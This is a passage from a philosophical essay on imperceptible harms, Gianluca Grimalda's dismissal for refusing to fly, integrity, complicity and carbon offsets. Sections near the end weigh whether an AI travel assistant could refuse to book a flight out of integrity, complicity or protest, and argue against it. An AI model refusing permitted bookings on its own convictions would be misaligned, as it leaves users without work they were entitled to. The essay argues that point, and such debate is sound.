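Spiekermann, who sides with Nefsky on this point, thinks the gap in Kagan's proof is in its second step. After each switch, the victim might say whether he is in pain and whether he feels the same as he did a moment ago. At some switch, he could say for the first time that he is in pain and also say that he feels the same as before. Kagan has to treat one of these answers as a mistake, but Spiekermann thinks both can be correct. Bath water can go from cold to lukewarm without any two neighbouring temperatures feeling different, and a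 bather can notice that it has become lukewarm without being able to say when.

For that to make sense, "feels the same as" can't be transitive. State 1 can feel like state 2, and state 2 like state 3, without state 1 feeling like state 3. Spiekermann finds this much easier to accept than circular preferences, because a preference guides choices, while a judgement of similarity only describes how things seem. He also points out that he isn't defending the paradox, which needs the premise that if the victim is free of pain after n switches, he is free of pain after one more. Spiekermann claims only that the victim can't feel a difference between the two states, and without transitivity this doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion.

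Donald Regan denies that harm can arise in this way. Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, calls the view he rejects the "ex nihilo" claim, because it implies that a series of changes can make things worse although none of the changes alters the value of anything. The bad result comes from nothing. He also notes that the leading theories of vagueness don't accept step 2 of the heap paradox as it stands. They differ over what happens instead:

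| Theory of vagueness | What it says about the heap | What a parallel view of pain would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | One particular grain makes the heap, but nobody can know which. | One switch crosses a hidden threshold. |
| Supervaluationist | Some grain makes the heap, but no particular grain can truly be called the one. | Every acceptable way of drawing the line has a switch that crosses it. |
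| Degree | Each grain makes "this is a heap" slightly more true. | Each switch makes the pain slightly worse. |

All three views would give a torturer some reason to worry about a single switch. But the parallel has the same weakness as the comparison with baldness. A threshold in the use of the word "pain" isn't necessarily a threshold in how anyone feels, and nobody suffers because a word has begun to apply to him. Kagan recognises this difference when he says that his argument doesn't solve the heap paradox, because a grain can make a visible difference to a pile without making it a heap.

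Kagan and Spiekermann disagree only about whether a change that the victim could never find by comparing neighbouring states can be a difference in felt pain. Spiekermann agrees that the victim would be wrong to think nothing has changed by the time he first reports pain. Kagan is willing to call the change "imperceptible" as long as his critics admit that it is a change in how the victim feels. Kagan's view is more natural if the report comes directly from the feeling, but Spiekermann's is stronger if a report can change because the victim is applying a vague word near its boundary.

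### What many reports would show

A single comparison is a crude test, and some philosophers propose using many. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning about the self-torturer is mistaken, and they apply their answer to cases in which many people each do an imperceptible harm. Spiekermann notes that they give a probabilistic version of the point about changing reports. The self-torturer may say the same thing about two neighbouring settings on any one occasion, but his average reports for the two settings can still differ over many occasions.

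Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates his pain from 0 to 10 at every setting, many times over. His ratings average 0 at setting 0 and 10 at setting 1,000. The changes between neighbouring averages must add up to 10, so

Average change per setting = (10 − 0) / 1,000 = 0.01 points.

Some pair of neighbours must differ by at least that much. If none did, the total could never reach 10.

Suppose that his ratings of one setting vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 point. If he rates two neighbouring settings once each, and the ratings follow a bell curve, he will give the stronger current the higher rating about 50.3% of the time. An experimenter would need about 80,000 ratings of each setting before a difference of 0.01 stood out clearly from chance. So his failure to tell neighbouring settings apart when he tries the dial is very weak evidence that they feel the same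 on average.

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore offered a related answer in 2006. In the passage Spiekermann quotes, they suggest that the pain a person feels at one setting might depend on the current just before it. Setting 500 could feel the same as 499 when the man moves directly between them, but slightly worse than 499 when he reaches each from 100. Comparing neighbouring settings directly would then hide the difference he wants to find. He would do better to approach each setting from many distant ones, record how often he reports each level of pain, and correct his preferences to match.

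These answers work well for the self-torturer, who wants to avoid a bad outcome for himself and can use any evidence that helps. Spiekermann doubts that they settle the torturers' case. The victim's corrected ranking of the settings may be the one he ought to have, but the torturers did not agree to follow it. On the view at issue, an act is wrong only if somebody experiences the harm, and Spiekermann objects that averages and corrected reports replace felt pain with something else.

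The objection has less force if the victim really does feel different from one occasion to the next. Suppose that with one more switch on, he would feel discomfort on 11 days out of 100 instead of 10. The extra switch then makes no difference on most days but adds one day of discomfort in every 100. No one can say which day, but he feels the discomfort. To maintain the objection, Spiekermann would have to say that only the victim's choice of words varies between those days. That seems less likely, because sensations do vary from moment to moment, but a table of reports can't rule it out by itself.

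### Moving everyone up one setting

Zach Barnett argued in 2018 that tiny contributions can matter even if every argument that relies on a long series of steps fails. A similar argument uses a single button press. In it, a thousand people wear Quinn's device, one at each setting from 0 to 999. Pressing the button moves everyone up by one setting, and nobody notices any change in their own pain.

Before the press, one person is at each setting from 0 to 999. Afterwards, one person is at each setting from 1 to 1,000. The only difference is that nobody is at setting 0 any longer and somebody is at setting 1,000. If it doesn't matter who is at which setting, the press makes the world worse by as much as taking one person from no pain to agony.

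This argument assumes that two outcomes are equally bad if they contain the same pains in different people. It doesn't rely on "feels the same as" being transitive, or on finding a boundary in a vague word. Someone can reject the assumption, or insist that an outcome can't be worse unless somebody notices being worse off. But they would then have to see no objection to a button that adds one case of agony to the list and removes one case of comfort, which is hard to accept.

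The total is again the one Parfit calculated, with a thousand people each moved a thousandth of the way further up the dial. But Parfit's victims are all at the same setting, so one press might do them more harm than average or none at all, depending on what that setting is. A torturer who doesn't know the setting should expect the average harm, for the same reason as the Sunday driver.

### If no single press makes anyone feel worse

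Spiekermann organises the whole debate around four claims that can't all be true:

- Only the difference an act makes, with everyone else's acts held fixed, can make it wrong.
- An act is wrong only if somebody can be expected to experience harm as a result.
- In some cases many acts together cause harm that people experience, although no single act changes what anyone experiences.
- Adding to the cause of the harm is always wrong.

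Parfit believes in unnoticeable pain, and so rejects the claim about experience. Kagan denies that such cases exist. On both views a single act makes things worse or might do so, so expected harm covers the torturers as well as the butcher's customers. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) similarly defends consequentialism by arguing that either many acts each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

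If both replies fail, the expected harm of pressing the button is zero, and the case against pressing it must rest on something else. Two candidates are Parfit's principle about sets of acts and Nefsky's later account of how an act can help without making a difference.

Spiekermann proposes that we stop holding everyone else's acts fixed. Suppose the victim can never feel one extra press but always feels two. Any two presses then form a set that makes a difference. A torturer's press contributes to expected harm, in Spiekermann's special sense, if there is some chance that the other torturer in such a pair will press and some chance that he won't. While the others are still deciding, each torturer has a reason not to press. Once 999 of them have pressed and can't take it back, the last one has no such reason, and Spiekermann thinks it is permissible for him to press.

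He applies the same test to Bob, who pours a pint of water into a natural flood. Nobody chooses how much other water there is, so Bob does nothing wrong. This casts doubt on Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison between a Sunday drive and a quart of water in a flooded river, because other people can still decide whether to drive.

The proposal has an odd result when the torturers press one after another. The 999th acts wrongly, because the last torturer might or might not press, but the last one acts permissibly, even though each turns the dial by one notch that the victim can't feel. The proposal also gives no way to calculate the expected harm, so we can't use it to tell whether a torturer who gained something by pressing would have enough reason to stop. Its advantage is that it explains why the choices of others matter, which Parfit's principle about sets leaves unclear.

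In practice, these disputes affect few cases. Parfit mentions car owners who don't repair the device that cleans their exhaust because each adds so little pollution to the city's air. Exhaust damages people's lungs whether or not they notice, so Shrader-Frechette's calculation of risk applies, and an assistant can recommend the repair without relying on a theory of pain.

If a user asks an assistant to choose a bright garden lamp in a town where the stars are fading from view, one lamp probably won't change what any neighbour sees. On Kagan's view, it still has a small chance of changing what each person who looks up sees. On Spiekermann's view, there is a reason to avoid the bright lamp as long as other households are still choosing theirs. Either reason is enough for the assistant to suggest a lamp with a shade that points the light downwards, which costs the user little and lights the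 path just as well.

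## A researcher who would not fly: integrity, complicity and protest

Shading a garden lamp takes so little money and effort that even a weak reason justifies it. Gianluca Grimalda, an Italian social scientist, gave up far more in 2023, when he lost his job at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy in Germany because he refused to take one flight. He concedes that individual action does little to cut emissions. If he still had good reason to refuse, part of that reason must be something other than the flight's effect on the climate. Like an AI assistant that refuses a request, he was working for someone else and declined an instruction.

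### The dismissal

From March 2023 Grimalda was on Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, studying how climate change and globalisation affect the people there. He flies only when he can find no other way to travel, and the institute had approved his plan to go there and back mostly by land and sea. The outward trip took 35 days and still included a flight from Singapore, according to Times Higher Education's *Climate researcher sacked for refusing to fly loses appeal* (2024).

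The institute expected him back on 10 September, but an armed robbery, volcanic activity and other problems delayed him. HuffPost's *Climate Researcher Who Refuses To Fly For Environmental Reasons Fired* reports that on 27 September it gave him five days to return. Only a plane could have got him to Kiel in time. He offered to make the journey overland in six weeks, on unpaid leave throughout, but the institute refused. Scientist Rebellion's *Forscher, der entlassen wurde, weil er sich weigerte zu fliegen* (2025), a press release from a campaign group he belongs to, dates the dismissal to 9 October. The dismissal letter gave no reason, according to AFP's *Climate researcher rejects being sacked for refusing to fly* (2023).

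The institute says it doesn't discuss personnel matters in public. It told Times Higher Education that it had always supported Grimalda's wish to travel without planes, and that it avoids flights within Germany and the EU as far as it can. Grimalda thinks his activism may have contributed to his dismissal. He had once chained himself to the entrance of a private airport in Milan, and he says the institute threatened to dismiss him when it learned of such protests.

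Grimalda sued, and the Labour Court in Kiel ruled against him on 22 February 2024. According to a press release from his side, *Scientist fired for refusing to take plane back from Papua New Guinea* (2024), the judge's reason was that an employee can't spend six weeks travelling when the employer demands an immediate return. The judge had proposed a compromise of two months' pay. Grimalda turned it down because he wanted a ruling that employers may not dismiss people for conscientious objection to flying.

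He never got that ruling because on 10 January 2025, during his appeal, both sides accepted a settlement that the regional labour court had proposed. According to Grimalda's account in Times Higher Education's *Researcher fired for refusing to fly awarded payout* (2025), the institute withdrew the original dismissal and cleared him of any breach of contract, and the contract ended because of "incompatible ideological convictions." The size of the payment is confidential, but he pledged €75,000 of it to climate causes. The settlement didn't decide whether an employer can dismiss someone for refusing to fly. Grimalda says the judge implicitly accepted that an employer can't, but his own lawyer said the law remains uncertain for employees like him.

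### What the flight would have added

In a 2023 *Guardian* article, *Refusing to fly has lost me my job as a climate researcher*, Grimalda put the emissions per passenger at 5.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the flight and 0.42 tonnes for the overland route. *Climate researcher fired for refusing to take planes awarded compensation*, in the *Independent*, gives his later figures of 4 tonnes and 0.4 tonnes. His refusal therefore saved between 3.6 and 4.9 tonnes, and the higher figure is about what a thousand of the rush-hour drives would emit. If warming is proportional to emissions, the estimate for Australia's Scarborough gas project implies that 4.9 tonnes warm the planet by about two trillionths of a degree.

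The social cost of carbon and Bressler's estimate of deaths give the following results:

Climate damage: 3.6 tonnes × $42 = $151, up to 4.9 tonnes × $190 = $931.

Expected deaths: 4.9 tonnes / 4,434 tonnes per death ≈ 1 in 900.

These figures assume that one fewer passenger reduces the airline's emissions by one passenger's share. A reader of Times Higher Education objected that the plane was going to fly anyway. Grimalda replied that the ships and trains he took would also have left without him, and that less money for airlines means fewer flights in future. This is the same dispute as the one about the butcher's crates of chickens. If airlines adjust their schedules to demand, there is a small chance that one unsold ticket will lead an airline to cancel a whole flight.

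The flight's expected harm was small but not zero. That harm can't explain the refusal, because Grimalda gave up a job he loved to prevent less than a thousand dollars' worth of damage. Someone who cared only about expected harm would have flown home, kept the salary and spent some of it on cutting emissions elsewhere.

Grimalda gave three reasons in his article for not flying. He wanted to stand by a commitment he had kept for more than ten years. He had promised the 1,800 participants in his research that he would return with low emissions, and he didn't want them to think of him as *giaman*, a word for a liar in Tok Pisin, one of the country's main languages. Most importantly, he hoped his example would lead others to act.

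The last of these is still about making a difference, but through other people rather than through the flight's emissions. The promise gives him a reason not to fly whatever the flight's effects, but that reason doesn't apply to anyone who hasn't made one. The commitment is harder to assess.

### Integrity

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that a person may refuse to take part in something even if refusing does no good. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objection and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

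If only results count, George should take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams objects that this treats George as a channel between other people's plans and the best outcome. George has built his life around certain convictions. A theory that tells him to set them aside whenever someone else is ready to do worse leaves him no actions that are really his own, and Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

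Grimalda's refusal is easier to defend than George's in one way, because nobody more eager to pollute would replace him. But George would have to work on weapons every day for years, while Grimalda's flight would have taken 32 hours, so it is less obvious that it could damage a life's commitments, especially when he had already flown on the outward trip. His rule was to fly only when there is no alternative, and he and the institute disagreed about whether he still had an alternative under its order.

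A common objection is that this kind of integrity is self-indulgent. The person avoids taking part, but the harm goes on and others may suffer for the refusal, as George's family would. Williams answered in a later essay that the charge is fair when people care more about being virtuous than about whatever is at stake. Someone who refuses because the weapons horrify him is thinking about the weapons rather than his own virtue. On this view, a person with integrity acts on what they care about, and integrity is not itself the motive.

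By that test, the evidence about Grimalda is mixed. He told Times Higher Education that when he began travelling slowly, he mainly wanted "to be at peace with myself," which is a concern about himself. But he also told The Independent that he would keep his promise to people who are exposed to climate change without being responsible for it, which suggests he was concerned about them too. Most people who make sacrifices probably have both motives, and wanting to be at peace with yourself doesn't mean you care any less about others.

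Marion Hourdequin applies integrity to the climate in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010). She responds to Sinnott-Armstrong and Johnson, who say people should campaign for laws but are free to emit. In her view, integrity requires people's private acts to fit their public commitments. A person who demands urgent cuts in emissions from everyone but makes none in their own life isn't living by a single set of values. Grimalda's refusal to fly fits her account closely, since it would be odd for him to blockade an airport and then board a plane he thought he could avoid.

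Sinnott-Armstrong's point about the petrol tax offers a reply, since a person can consistently want a rule that binds everybody while declining to go first. Whether flying is inconsistent therefore depends on the person's commitments. It is consistent with "governments should tax flights," but hard to reconcile with "nobody should fly when they can take a ship."

Hourdequin's argument is also weaker against people who don't care about the climate, because their flights fit their values. She could say that they ought to care. But then they would still need a reason to express that concern by not flying, and the no-difference argument was meant to show that they have none.

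### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) begins with acts people do together. His central example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand Allied bombers took part in raids that killed about 25,000 people. Most of the deaths came from a firestorm that one fewer aircraft would hardly have changed. An airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz holds that he is accountable anyway, because he intentionally took part in what the crews did together.

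Nefsky explains how this works with a milder example of Kutz's. Two friends are on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend who fetched the drinks did no damage, but may owe the gardener an apology or part of the cost because the damage came from their joint project. Kutz calls each friend an "inclusive" author of what they did together.

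Airline passengers, like people driving to work, have no joint project. Kutz recognises that much environmental damage is "unstructured" in this way, and his account of Dresden doesn't cover it. Kahn makes the absence of a shared plan part of her definition of such harms. For example, when affluent newcomers price poorer residents out of a neighbourhood, nobody has to intend this or coordinate with anyone else.

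Nefsky suggests a way to extend Kutz's view. People who fly aren't cooperating with each other, but people who cut their emissions to limit climate change can be. Grimalda and the other members of Scientist Rebellion have a joint project, and travelling by cargo ship is his part in it. If shared plans give people a reason to stay out of harmful projects, they might also give them a reason to join good ones.

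Nefsky's more serious doubt is whether taking part gives anyone a reason to act differently. The friend at the car is accountable for the flowers but did nothing wrong. Kutz can answer that the friend had no reason to expect the damage, while the airman knew what the raid would do. But the airman also knew that his absence would save nobody. Some readers will still think he was wrong to take part, and others will think he was accountable but did not act wrongly. He may want to avoid being accountable, but Nefsky points out that this reason concerns his own position, when the problem was to find one that concerns the victims. The appeal to integrity faces the same objection.

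### Protest and its audience

Grimalda's refusal was also a protest. "I am prepared to pay this price, if it helps raising awareness," he said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. In *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979), Thomas Hill asks why people admire someone who denounces a grave injustice with no hope of stopping it. He answers that the protester dissociates himself from the people responsible. This matters most when he belongs to the group doing wrong, since others could reasonably take his silence for consent.

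Grimalda belongs to such a group. He describes flying as a privilege of the elite, "researchers from western countries included." By taking the ship, he showed the people of Bougainville that he didn't side with those whose emissions endanger them.

But a protest needs an audience, and Grimalda had one because he was documenting his fieldwork in a social media thread, which had reached 133 posts when the ultimatum came. Newspapers in several countries covered his dismissal, and more than 9,000 people signed a petition for his reinstatement. If he had gone home by ship and told nobody, he would have kept his commitment without protesting. Hill could say that a person can dissociate himself from a wrong in his own mind, but this is hard to distinguish from integrity.

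The size of the sacrifice mattered as well. A bumper sticker like the one in Nefsky's example would have been an easier way for Grimalda to state his view, but almost nobody would have noticed it. Losing a job convinces people that the speaker means what he says. Yet if that is why the sacrifice was worthwhile, its value depends on how many people it persuades, which is again a claim about making a difference. Grimalda is not quite consistent here. He calls the hope of influencing others his most important reason, but he wrote in a letter, quoted in ZME Science's *This researcher doesn't want to travel by plane to reduce his emissions*, that instrumental rationality "is no longer applicable."

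### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky argues that neither participation nor fairness can explain why people should act unless the act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome.

Parfit's water cart shows the difficulty with appealing to fairness. Suppose someone keeps her pint, and the others complain that this is unfair because they gave theirs up for the thirsty men. She could give up as much as they did by pouring her pint into the sand, but that would not satisfy them. They want her to put the water in the cart because they think it would help the men, which the no-difference argument denies.

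In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky tries to explain how an act that makes no difference could still help. Adding a pint helps while the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people add theirs, even if no man would notice the missing drop. Once there is plenty, another pint is superfluous.

On this account, refusing a flight can help to limit climate change. How much the planet will warm is not yet settled, and it could warm more partly because too many people kept flying. The reason to refuse concerns the people in danger, as do Grimalda's remarks about the villagers. It doesn't depend on his feelings about himself, a shared plan or publicity.

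The account's main weakness is that it gives no measure of how strong the reason is. Asker doubts that it is strong enough to outweigh a minor convenience, and Grimalda's job was much more than that. Unlike expected harm, a reason to help that stays the same whether the act saves a gram or a tonne can't be compared with a salary.

Building on Nefsky's account, Kahn argues that people have a duty to avoid acts of a kind likely to combine into serious harm in the near future, when restraint could help prevent that harm. This duty applies when political solutions would come too late, and other considerations can outweigh it. The main duty is to work with others for institutions that prevent the harm reliably and share the burden fairly. Kahn prefers her duty to one based on Parfit's principle about sets of acts because many people ignore moral principles that no authority enforces, and her duty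 is more likely to protect the victims when they do.

### What a group can owe

Activists often reason that together we can solve a problem, so together we must, and so I should help. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* defends this reasoning against two objections. One is that hardly any individual can significantly affect whether the problem gets solved. The other is that only moral agents can have obligations, and "the affluent people of the world" are not an agent because they have no common beliefs, plans or decisions.

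He starts with one person's obligation. A person must do something if two conditions hold:

1. It is morally important that the person does it.
2. The person would be sure to do it, in the normal way, if they cared as much as morality can demand.

To care about something, in his sense, is to be disposed to notice what affects it and to spend resources on it. By the same test, the members of a group share an obligation if the result is important and would come about if they all cared enough. Each member is an agent who can care, so the group itself doesn't have to be one.

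This explains why people can be at fault for a harm that none of them could have prevented. If affluent people cared as they should, emissions would fall. Emissions haven't fallen, which shows that many of these people don't care enough. The account is less helpful about particular acts. A person who cares about the climate would do something, but that might be the campaigning Sinnott-Armstrong recommends. Björnsson also allows that some acts are better than anyone can demand, and giving up a career to avoid one flight seems to be one of them. He claims only to show that the activist's view is coherent, so he doesn't need to settle either point.

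### Whose integrity an assistant could protect

When an assistant books a flight, there are three parties whose integrity might be at stake: the user, the provider and the model.

The user's integrity is the easiest case. If Grimalda had asked an assistant for a way home from Bougainville, the fastest flight would have been a bad answer, and a good assistant would have looked for cargo ships. An assistant could also mention the night train to a user who has said they want to fly less. In both cases the reason comes from the user's own convictions, so refusing to help a user who is content to fly would not protect that user's integrity.

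Hourdequin's argument can also apply to a provider. A company that publicly promises to cut emissions, but has its assistant list the plane first for every short trip, can be accused of not meaning what it says. The same goes for an employer that uses an assistant to book travel. The Kiel Institute's stated policy on flights within the EU, for example, would be a good reason to have such an assistant show trains first on those routes. Commitments like these support a default, which the provider or employer can set in the general rules it gives the model instead of leaving the model to decide case by case.

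Williams's argument is hard to apply to the model itself. George has spent years forming convictions, and he would have to live with having betrayed them. Training gives a model fairly stable tendencies, some of which look like values. But nobody has shown that acting against these tendencies harms the model the way working on weapons would harm George.

Even if it did, the charge of self-indulgence would be harder to answer. Grimalda lost his own job for refusing to fly. When an assistant refuses to book a flight, it loses nothing, and the user is left with the delay and trouble. I think this is the most important difference between the two cases. People can reasonably make large sacrifices for their convictions, but that doesn't entitle them to impose sacrifices on others, as an assistant's refusal would.

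Complicity applies more readily to an assistant and its user than to airline passengers, because the passengers share no plan, whereas the assistant and user both work towards the user's trip. If an assistant can have intentions of the kind Kutz requires, it is an inclusive author of the trip. If it can't, the provider's staff, who built it to help with such requests, are the more natural people to hold accountable. Either way, complicity only makes the helper accountable for whatever is wrong with the user's plan. It is therefore a strong reason not to help two men plan a poisoning, but it adds little reason to refuse a request for a flight, since the user doesn't share a harmful plan with the other passengers.

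Protest is a weak reason for an AI assistant to refuse to book a flight. Only the user sees the refusal, and they didn't ask for a protest. The assistant gives up nothing by refusing, so its refusal can't show sincerity as Grimalda's did. A provider that wants to speak out about aviation can publish a statement without interfering with its customers' holidays. An assistant can still help a user who wants to protest, for example by drafting a letter to an employer.

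Nefsky's account of helping depends least on what kind of thing the assistant is. Its test is whether acts of a certain kind could be part of what limits the harm, and the provider can apply that test when deciding how the model should respond. Björnsson's account applies only to agents who can care. If the model can't, the people who train and use it still share the obligation, and a developer who cared enough would probably have the model mention the option of going by train.

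The test also favours a suggestion over a refusal, which is superfluous if the user will certainly book the same seat elsewhere.

Suppose the Kiel Institute had told a travel assistant to book Grimalda on the first available plane. The assistant would have had no promise to the villagers and no career to risk, and he could still have refused to board. It could have pointed out that he had declined to fly and had offered to come home overland in six weeks on unpaid leave, and then made the booking.

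## A flight with an offset: paying to cancel a small harm

Grimalda gave up his flight and lost his job. Many travel companies sell passengers with the same worry a cheaper option, which is to take the flight and pay for an offset. If the offset works, the flight and the payment together leave no more carbon dioxide in the air than staying home would have, so the passenger can accept that emissions do harm and still say that the trip doesn't add to it.

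### One booking from London to Bangkok

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a return flight from London to Bangkok for a holiday. John, Askell and Wilkinson use this trip as their example in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. They put the distance at 19,063 kilometres and assume that each passenger adds a tonne of carbon dioxide every 3,077 kilometres.

Emissions: 19,063 / 3,077 = 6.2 tonnes.

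This is a high estimate. If the plane burns 3 litres of kerosene per passenger every 100 kilometres, a plausible rate for economy class, the trip emits about 1.4 tonnes. Contrails and roomier seats raise the figure. Brian Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, thinks one more passenger probably adds far less than a proportionate share. But Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, advises people who offset to overestimate, which favours the higher figure.

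Broome gives a price of about $10 a tonne. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) cites $210 for a year's emissions of just over 14 tonnes, or about $15 a tonne.

Price of the offset: 6.2 × $10 = $62, up to 6.2 × $15 = $93.

By Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne, the flight has about a 1 in 700 chance of causing a death. (John and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.0009 deaths, but their own inputs yield 0.0014.) The damage is between $260 and $1,178, based on the US range for the social cost of carbon. If the $62 offset really cancels all of this harm, it costs less than a quarter of even the lowest damage estimate.

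### What the payment buys

Some offsets pay for avoided emissions. The money might help build a wind farm, supply efficient cooking stoves or pay a landowner not to fell a forest. Others pay for removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing trees or running machines that capture the gas and store it underground. Removal by machine costs hundreds of dollars a tonne, so an offset priced at $10 a tonne almost always pays for avoided emissions or for trees.

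Sellers issue one credit for each tonne they say they have avoided or removed. A credit cancels a tonne only if it meets three conditions:

- **Additionality:** the cut would not have happened without the payment. A wind farm that was going to make a profit anyway fails this test.
- **Permanence:** the carbon stays out of the air for as long as the passenger's carbon stays in it. According to the Australian Conservation Foundation's *Why offsets do not work*, about 40% of emitted carbon is still in the air after 100 years and 20 to 25% after 1,000. The foundation campaigns against offsets, but the point about trees doesn't depend on its politics. A forest that burns down after thirty years has only delayed the emissions.
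- **No leakage:** the emissions don't simply move. If loggers leave a protected forest and fell the one next to it, the atmosphere gains nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landowner sells 100 credits for protecting a forest, each meant to cancel one tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody was going to fell the trees that hold 60 of those tonnes. Loggers release 10 of the other 40 anyway by felling more trees in the next valley, and a fire later releases another 10. The 100 credits have cancelled 20 tonnes.

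Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so the seller has to estimate it. This estimate is called the baseline. Both seller and buyer gain from a baseline with a high estimate of felling, because it yields more credits to sell and so lowers their price. The people who would lose from an exaggerated baseline take no part in the sale.

### Broome's duty to offset

Broome thinks most well-off people have a duty to bring their net emissions to zero, but not because of the good this would do. He estimates that a few hundred dollars spent on offsetting a year's emissions would lengthen other people's lives by a day or two in total. The same money could cure someone of tuberculosis, adding years or decades to their life.

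The duty comes from justice instead. People owe duties of justice to particular others, and these duties can forbid harming someone even for a better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill a hospital visitor to save five patients with her organs. Broome argues that emissions are unjust because people cause the harm by acting rather than by failing to help, know about it, do it mostly for their own benefit, and don't compensate the victims. They could also easily stop causing it, since offsets are cheap.

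The flight also differs from the rush-hour drive in whom it harms. Broome thinks drivers do each other no injustice, because each delays the rest and suffers the same delay in return, whereas rich emitters mostly harm people who do little to harm them. This reasoning doesn't excuse the harm drivers do to bus passengers or to residents who breathe the exhaust.

Broome prefers offsetting to compensation because the victims are spread across the world and over many centuries, and nobody knows how much each is owed. An offset avoids this problem by preventing the harm. The molecules removed don't have to be the ones the plane emitted, because every molecule of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally.

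The argument is weak on who the victims are. If a whole generation cut its emissions, couples would meet and conceive at different times, and within a few generations the population would consist of different people. Someone born into the hotter world couldn't complain of being worse off, since they would otherwise never have been born. Broome accepts this excuse for generations but not for individuals, because he thinks one person's emissions change few births. That is hard to reconcile with his later argument about chaotic weather. If one drive can rearrange storms around the world within decades, it will also change when a great many people conceive. The duty of justice would then protect mainly people who are already alive or will be born soon. Harm to later generations would matter only under the duty to do good, which giving to the tuberculosis charity fulfills better than offsetting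 does.

Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life from others is also uncertain. In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), he puts the figure for an average American at six or seven years if the world does very little about climate change, and six months if it does a moderate amount.

### Whether the offset protects the people whom the flight endangers

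John and colleagues argue that an offset doesn't prevent a flight's harm, because weather is chaotic. A plane that emits over the Atlantic in May sets off one chain of changes in the weather, and trees planted in the Congo Basin in June set off another. The second chain doesn't undo the first, so the offset benefits different people from those the flight harms.

They compare the passenger to Marvin, who enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives a fire-safety charity enough money to prevent at least as many deaths. Nobody thinks the donation makes the fire permissible.

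In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity (2021) had already considered when a person can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another that reduces risk. They defend their answer with the example of a lottery that decides who will suffer a harm. Everyone's number is on a ball in a bag, and somebody shakes the bag just before the draw. This probably changes who gets hurt, but it makes nobody more likely to be hurt. Only someone whose prospects have become worse can complain of recklessness, so nobody can complain of it here.

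They apply the idea to people who go boating upstream of a town:

- Meg's motorboat leaks toxin into the river, but she runs an extractor that takes the same amount out.
- Peg rows, which only stirs the toxin already in the water.
- Greg takes out his motorboat on the same river as Meg but runs his extractor on a different one.

Meg and Peg may each change who falls ill, but neither increases anybody's risk. Greg increases the risk for one town and reduces it for another, and people in the first town can object. Barry and Cullity think a passenger who buys enough removals at the right time is like Meg, because nobody can say in advance which people the flight endangers and which the offset protects.

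This answer is convincing against the argument from chaos. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing also changes the timing of traffic, and so eventually changes who has an accident. If rearranging harm were as bad as adding to it, hardly any act would be innocent. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) also accepts that offsets shift harm between people but denies that this has to be unjust.

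John and colleagues reply with the case of Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd. She then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. As far as she knows, this lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, yet she has clearly done wrong. But Carolina intends to kill people, and when she fires, she has no plan to throw the vest. A passenger who buys the offset along with the ticket differs in both respects, so the case doesn't show that balancing the risk is worthless.

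A more serious limit is that Barry and Cullity defend only removals. They deny that paying other people not to emit clears the passenger in the same way. The lottery bag alone doesn't explain the difference, since an avoided tonne and a removed tonne leave the same amount of gas in the air. Perhaps they think that someone who throws a stone into a crowd isn't excused by paying a stranger not to throw one. If they are right, their defence doesn't cover the avoided emissions that make up much of the market for cheap offsets, including most of Broome's examples.

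Timing matters too, because a tree removes carbon years after the plane has emitted it. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets lag a year behind emissions that would have stayed in the air for 1,000 years, about a thousandth of the harm remains. This reduces Broome's estimate of the harm from a lifetime's emissions from six months of lost life to about four hours. If the trees take an average of fifteen years to absorb the carbon, still only 1.5% of the harm remains, provided the carbon then stays in the trees or their replacements.

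Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that justice requires more than cancelling today's flight. Carbon dioxide from earlier flights is still doing harm, so a person should keep offsetting until their net lifetime emissions are zero. Almost everyone would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit for a time.

### Why other wrongs can't be bought off

People often mock offsets by comparing them with payments that would obviously excuse nothing, such as paying a stranger to be faithful after cheating on your partner. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* examines such payments using the example of Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. His donation helps animals other than the ones he eats.

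Foerster asks separately whether the donation can make eating meat permissible and whether it can leave Jeff no worse a person. Under several moral theories, the donation doesn't make eating meat permissible. A consequentialist who demands the best available result, for example, will object that Jeff could give the $200 and also eat vegetables. Foerster is more sympathetic to the idea that a good act can offset the blame for a bad one, provided the person is motivated at least partly by what makes the act good. Jeff therefore earns little credit if he gives only to keep his own moral record clean.

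Readers took Foerster's argument to be about carbon offsetting, and he corrected them in a 2019 blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting*. He compares buying a carbon offset for a flight to repairing faulty brakes before driving, which prevents harm to pedestrians rather than making up for it afterward. The comparison holds only as far as the offset works. If it cancels a fifth of the flight's emissions, the other four fifths remain.

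John and colleagues also offer a general argument against any payment that leaves the original victims harmed:

1. Suppose such a payment can make at least one wrong act permissible.
2. Line up a series of acts that starts with this one and ends with Marvin's arson, each only very slightly worse than the one before.
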